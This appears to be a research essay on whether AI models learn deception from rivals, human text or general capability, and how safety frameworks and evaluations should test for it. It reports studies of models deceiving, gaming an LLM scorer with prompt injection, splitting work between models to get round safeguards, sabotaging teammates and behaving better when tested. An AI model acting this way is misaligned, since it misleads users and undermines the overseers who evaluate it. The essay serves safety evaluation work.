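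Evan Hubinger included a version of this idea, called "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a system only on mathematics, science and engineering, and use it only for technical problems. He hoped such a system could be very capable without having to model humans. But it couldn't do the many jobs that depend on understanding people, so a company that built one would lose most of its customers to less cautious competitors.

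Keeping people out of the training data is also harder than it sounds. Scientists write their papers to persuade reviewers, and program code contains notes from one engineer to another. Biology texts describe deception too, such as the cuttlefish's split display, and explain whom it fools and why. A capable enough system might also work out a good deal about its makers from the problems they choose to give it.

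Developers have not tried anything as drastic as STEM AI with a leading model, but researchers have removed narrower subjects from training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the subject and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated questions. They still did poorly on the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, but they could use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

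This is encouraging for withholding facts, but deception may be a different kind of knowledge. Nobody can deduce the details of a laboratory procedure from general principles, but a clever system might well deduce that people act on their beliefs, and that it can change their actions by changing those beliefs. If so, it could reinvent deception even if a filter had removed the examples from its training text.

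In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models, also with 6.9 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Models trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions more often in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

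The experiment supports part of Masters's concern by showing that training text can change how a model tends to act, but it doesn't show that the text determines what the model is able to do. Tice and colleagues changed the discussion of AI in the training data and kept the novels, court reports and political histories, so all their models were trained on plenty of text about human deceit. A model that chose the honest action more often may have been just as capable of the dishonest one.

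Filtering pretraining data may even make some behaviour harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) added toxic text from an internet forum to a small model's pretraining data. The model formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, and the researchers could then suppress its toxic output more effectively. The same could be true of lying, since a model that has never read about lies might be worse at recognising its own and other people's, but nobody has tested this.

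The decisive test, which is one part of the ideal experiment, would compare how well two models deceive. Neither model would ever have faced a rival, and both would be equally good at mathematics, science and programming, but only one would have read accounts of lies, bluffs and betrayals. No published experiment has made this comparison, and none has produced a generally capable system without either rivals or human text to serve as a baseline for the two models.

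A useful addition would be to reward both models for misleading a fixed listener and record how their lies develop. If the skill comes from human text, the filtered model should produce few lies for the reward to strengthen, so it should begin deceiving much later than the other model. If general capability is enough, the filtered model should soon invent its own lies. Some of these might be unlike anything people have written about, so the experimenters would need a way to recognise those too.

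## What the evidence means for threat models and capability tests

A threat model describes who could cause harm with a system, how they would do it and what abilities it would take. Some threat models for deception involve a person who uses an AI system to mislead other people. Others involve a system that misleads its own developers or users in pursuit of a goal they didn't give it. The four candidate answers differ on which systems could deceive well enough to be dangerous in either case.

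Two imaginary models differ in their training. The code model learns only from program code and mathematics, with automatic checks on its answers. The assistant first learns from ordinary human text, and its developer then trains it in a simulated market where it competes with other learning agents.

### Who would be safer without multi-agent training

If rivals are necessary, the code model could be excellent at mathematics and still be a poor liar, and the assistant would become dangerous only in the simulated market. The developer could then protect everyone who deals with the assistant by leaving out the market and avoiding less obvious kinds of competition, such as repeatedly repairing a grader while the model finds ways around it. But the strict version of this view has counterexamples, including Kuhn's solution to his card game and the three-year-olds who began to deceive after lessons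 about minds. These involve only simple deception, so rivals could still be necessary for more advanced kinds, but a developer whose only precaution was to avoid rivals would be relying on that unproven possibility.

If general capability is enough, both models become dangerous once they are clever enough and know enough about the people they deal with. If human engineers review the code model's work, it might learn about them by seeing which changes they question and which they approve within a minute, much as Soares's imaginary AI learned from delays at the laboratory. Avoiding the market would not stop the assistant from becoming a skilled deceiver, though it might leave it less inclined to deceive.

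If models learn to deceive from human text, the code model should be bad at deceiving people, apart from what it picks up from engineers' comments. The assistant would already be good at it before competing with anyone, so filtering its training text would help more than keeping it away from rivals.

Hammond and colleagues showed that a model can learn a trick from very little text. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on 120 invented documents that mentioned prompt injections, which are commands that override another model's instructions. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score on a scale from 0 to 10. When the model believed another language model would score the reviews, it tried a prompt injection in 4% of cases and got the scorer to return 1,000. It never tried this when it believed a person would score them. When asked for the lowest possible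 score, it adapted the trick to get −1,000. But the documents had described the trick, so the experiment doesn't show that a model needs text to discover one.

On the mixed view, both models pose some danger, and the market makes the assistant more dangerous. Keeping models out of competition then gives developers less protection the more skilled those models already are. Language models are already very skilled at persuasion by text. Models with no known training against other persuaders have at least matched coached debating champions. Language models have shown much less ability to hold an alliance together when its members have reasons to leave, so keeping them out of competition might make more difference there.

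Judging each model separately can also underestimate the danger. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which single models produced the insecure code that researchers wanted in fewer than 3% of attempts. When the researchers divided the work between Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but had strict safeguards, and a weaker Llama model whose safeguards they had bypassed, the two models together succeeded 43% of the time. Someone could similarly use a coding model for the technical side of a fraud and a more conversational model to write the emails.

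### What competition might select for

Ngo's argument covers motivations as well as skills, and Hammond and colleagues largely share his concern about motivations. They think evolution plausibly made people vengeful, aggressive, dishonest and spiteful towards outsiders, and that competitive training could select for the same traits in AI systems. For example, this might happen when developers reward systems for beating others rather than for doing well, or give them directly opposed goals.

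Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. An agent rewarded for its own score learns not to do this, but one rewarded for its lead over the rival learns to be spiteful, because the trade increases its lead by 2 points. Equally skilled agents can therefore learn opposite habits if they are rewarded differently.

Selection can also continue after training, because companies and users copy the systems that perform well and drop the others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) simulated this process, as Hammond and colleagues report. Copies of one model repeatedly played a game that tempted them to be selfish, and later generations could inherit strategies from successful predecessors. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Groups of GPT-4 models started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini's rate fluctuated and was often below 60%. The same selection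 process can therefore affect models differently, depending on how they behaved at the start.

The evidence that competition gives AI systems harmful motivations is still thin. Hammond and colleagues rely mostly on an analogy with evolution and a few results, such as an agent that learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. They also say that models may pick up vengefulness and similar traits from human text. Finding such a trait in a language model therefore wouldn't show that competition caused it.

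Hammond and colleagues ask researchers to test whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own results and, if so, whether the effect survives later training and carries over to other tasks. They also want evaluators to test agents with many kinds of partners and opponents, including malicious ones, and to create situations in which an agent seems to have a chance to cheat its partners unobserved. They wrote in early 2025 that developers were testing systems in isolation, which would miss most of these problems.

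### How current safety frameworks treat manipulation

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result.

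The company calls this threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is new. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model because it expects that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. The threshold covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others. A separate level covers a model that understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough to undermine human control.

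Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new leading model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, the company looks at factors such as the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and it may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

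This makes sense if manipulation skill rises with general capability. But if the mixed view is right, training among rivals could make a model much more manipulative while barely changing its general scores. The company could catch this by repeating the manipulation tests after any such training, regardless of the model's benchmark scores. Outsiders would have difficulty checking its decision, because the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

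OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. An earlier framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, but the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

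In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet the framework's criteria, without specifying which ones it fails, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The company instead addresses persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on their use in political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It still studies whether models can undermine safeguards, including by deceiving people or conspiring with the models that oversee them.

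Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by OpenAI's reasons. He pointed to the most dangerous level in the old framework, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for the models researchers have tested so far, because their effects on political opinions mostly faded within months. But a model at the old top level for persuasion could plausibly cause severe harm, and a company that no longer measures persuasion might not notice a model approaching that level.

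OpenAI has since returned to harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sets no levels for manipulation and describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release. Monitoring is a reasonable approach to influence campaigns, which can leave patterns across many accounts. But it only finds harm that has already begun, and it may miss a single well-chosen lie in a private conversation.

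The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies less choice about which risks to assess. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must therefore assess manipulation even if it doesn't meet their own definition of severe harm.

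The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, appeals to the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely. Under OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, a risk that the company can't measure doesn't qualify for tracking. The chapter also requires lighter tests at points throughout a model's life, such as particular stages of development. A company could make training among competing agents one of those stages.

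The manipulation rules are still being developed. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the European Commission and companies that had signed the code discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios. At a later meeting, on 17 July, they discussed how information from real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

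### How much help to give a model

A model that wins 20% of its games in a zero-shot test can do at least that well against those opponents, apart from luck, and it might do much better with help. In poker, for example, written advice cut language models' losses to a near-perfect program by about half without any further training. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because people keep finding better prompts and tools after the test. However, the result is a lower bound only for similar situations, so a model that fools a gullible program 90% of the time may fool people far less often.

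How much help evaluators should give a model in a test depends on the threat. Someone who can only send messages to a model can still write good instructions and connect it to other software, so evaluators should do the same. Someone who can download the model can also train it further, so OpenAI's framework calls for testing with extra training if the company plans to release a model's weights. When the concern is what the model does by itself, evaluators should give it whatever it would have in normal use, such as a memory of earlier dealings with the same person.

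The EU code has similar requirements. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies must test a model with up-to-date methods that match its expected use and the abilities of likely misusers. These methods include better prompts, more computing time for each answer, extra tools and further training. Companies must also reduce the chance that the model deceives its evaluators.

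Comparing several levels of help can also show where a skill comes from. Suppose a model deceives its opponents in 20% of games when unaided, 45% with written advice and 50% after practice. It apparently already had most of the ability and only needed to be told how to use it. If the figures are instead 20%, 22% and 60%, nearly all of the improvement came from practice.

### Choosing opponents

A model's opponents can change its score as much as help does. The program in the poker tests never exploits a model that bluffs too often or too rarely. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's false promises soon stopped fooling other copies of GPT-5.2 but kept fooling Llama.

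An average over different opponents can hide which ones a model is able to deceive. In a test with equal numbers of trusting and wary listeners, a model that fools 90% of the trusting ones and 10% of the wary ones has the same average as a model that fools half of each. The first would be more useful for mass fraud and the second for deceiving an auditor. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for trusting listeners, wary listeners and opponents that learn during the test.

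Tests of manipulation need some human listeners. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios, in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that the company's new manipulation tests included human participants. In the method that Google DeepMind (2026) later published, researchers randomly assign people to one of three conditions: no AI, a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, or a model without that steering. They measure people's attitudes before and after, and what people do. Random assignment lets the researchers measure how much the model changed people's views, and comparing the two AI conditions helps them separate how well the model manipulates from how often it tries.

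### Scoring skill apart from willingness

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to measure skill and willingness separately. At the start of each mission, five players secretly choose whether to cooperate or sabotage it. They then play cards, discuss what happened and try to identify any saboteurs. The rules stay the same across ten stories, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. The researchers tested 12 models in more than 1,000 games.

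Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time, compared with 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when Claude chose sabotage, it succeeded in nearly half its attempts, the highest rate of any model tested. Claude would therefore look harmless in a test that only counted attempts, but like the most dangerous model in one that only measured the success rate per attempt. Gemini attempted sabotage 16 times as often, so even if its attempts were half as likely to succeed, it would complete eight times as many.

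Claude's success rate comes from unusual games, though. It chose sabotage about a quarter of the time in the fantasy story and in a crime story that reverses the usual moral roles, and almost never in the other eight. It might be less effective, or unwilling to try its best, in the hospital story. Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring willingness in games where models choose their roles and skill in games where roles are assigned at random.

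The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that a model may cooperate in a test only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, and may stop cooperating once it becomes more capable. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, which is easy with famous puzzles such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The foundation recommends testing separate abilities and tendencies, such as judging whether others are trustworthy, choosing allies and keeping promises when doing so is against the model's interests, each in many different tasks. Separate tests would help with coalitions, where a single win rate doesn't show whether a model chose good partners, persuaded them to join or kept them from leaving.

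### Testing again after training among rivals

A developer that trains an assistant in a simulated market should test its strategic and deceptive skill, and its willingness to use that skill, before and after training. Both tests should use the same instructions, amount of help and opponents, including some opponents the model doesn't face in training. Comparing the assistant with a copy that receives the same amount of varied, difficult training without rivals would show how much of any change came from competition.

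Win rates alone aren't enough to test for deception, because training on hidden-role games made one model more evasive outside the games but no better at deceiving an unfamiliar opponent. The second round of tests should therefore include ordinary work and count misleading omissions as well as false statements. Developers should also repeat the tests after any later training meant to make the model honest, since that training might remove the evasiveness only in the situations it covers.

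Agents can learn from rivals after release too. The bidders that won more contracts after rewriting their own instructions did so with no change to their weights. An agent with a lasting memory could do the same in real negotiations, so the results of a test before release may no longer be accurate a year later.

### When elicitation overstates the danger

If evaluators remove a model's refusals, train it on persuasive conversations and tell it to deceive, a high score may reflect what they did more than the model people actually use. Developers might then spend money on unnecessary safeguards or hold back a useful product. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, for example, open persuasion moved opinions far more than hidden persuasion during everyday use did, so a developer who used the open-persuasion result to predict the effect of everyday use would greatly overestimate it.

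A model's highest test score can be useful even if it is a poor forecast of ordinary behavior, because a fraudster won't use the model in the ordinary way. Google DeepMind notes that other people may put much more effort into bringing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. A score obtained through extensive effort is therefore appropriate for a threat model in which someone has the means and motive to do the same work, but less appropriate for judging what an unmodified assistant would do for an honest user.

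Ordinary-use tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model deceives in one conversation in 1,000, a test with 200 conversations has about an 82% chance of finding no deception. The same model would deceive in about 1,000 conversations a day if it had a million.

Heavy elicitation doesn't always produce a higher score either. When Olson and colleagues used versions of open models whose refusals had been disabled, some chose sabotage much more often, but the altered models were worse at achieving their goals. Evaluators should therefore test both the original and the altered model, report results for ordinary use and heavy elicitation separately, and describe how much work went into each.

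Developers could use the same methods to test the four candidate answers themselves.

| Candidate answer | Test that could expose its error | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are necessary | Put a model that has never trained among adapting rivals against unfamiliar opponents that learn | It deceives them as well as a model that has trained among rivals |
| General capability is enough | Compare two models that are equally good at mathematics, science and programming, only one of which has read accounts of deceit | The model that has not read them remains much worse at deceiving, even with good elicitation |
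| Human text supplies the experience second-hand | Reward a capable model that has read no accounts of deceit for misleading a fixed listener | It soon invents effective lies of its own |
| General capability gives a base that practice with rivals sharpens | Give two copies of a capable model equally hard and varied practice, one against rivals and one alone | Both become equally good at deceiving new opponents |
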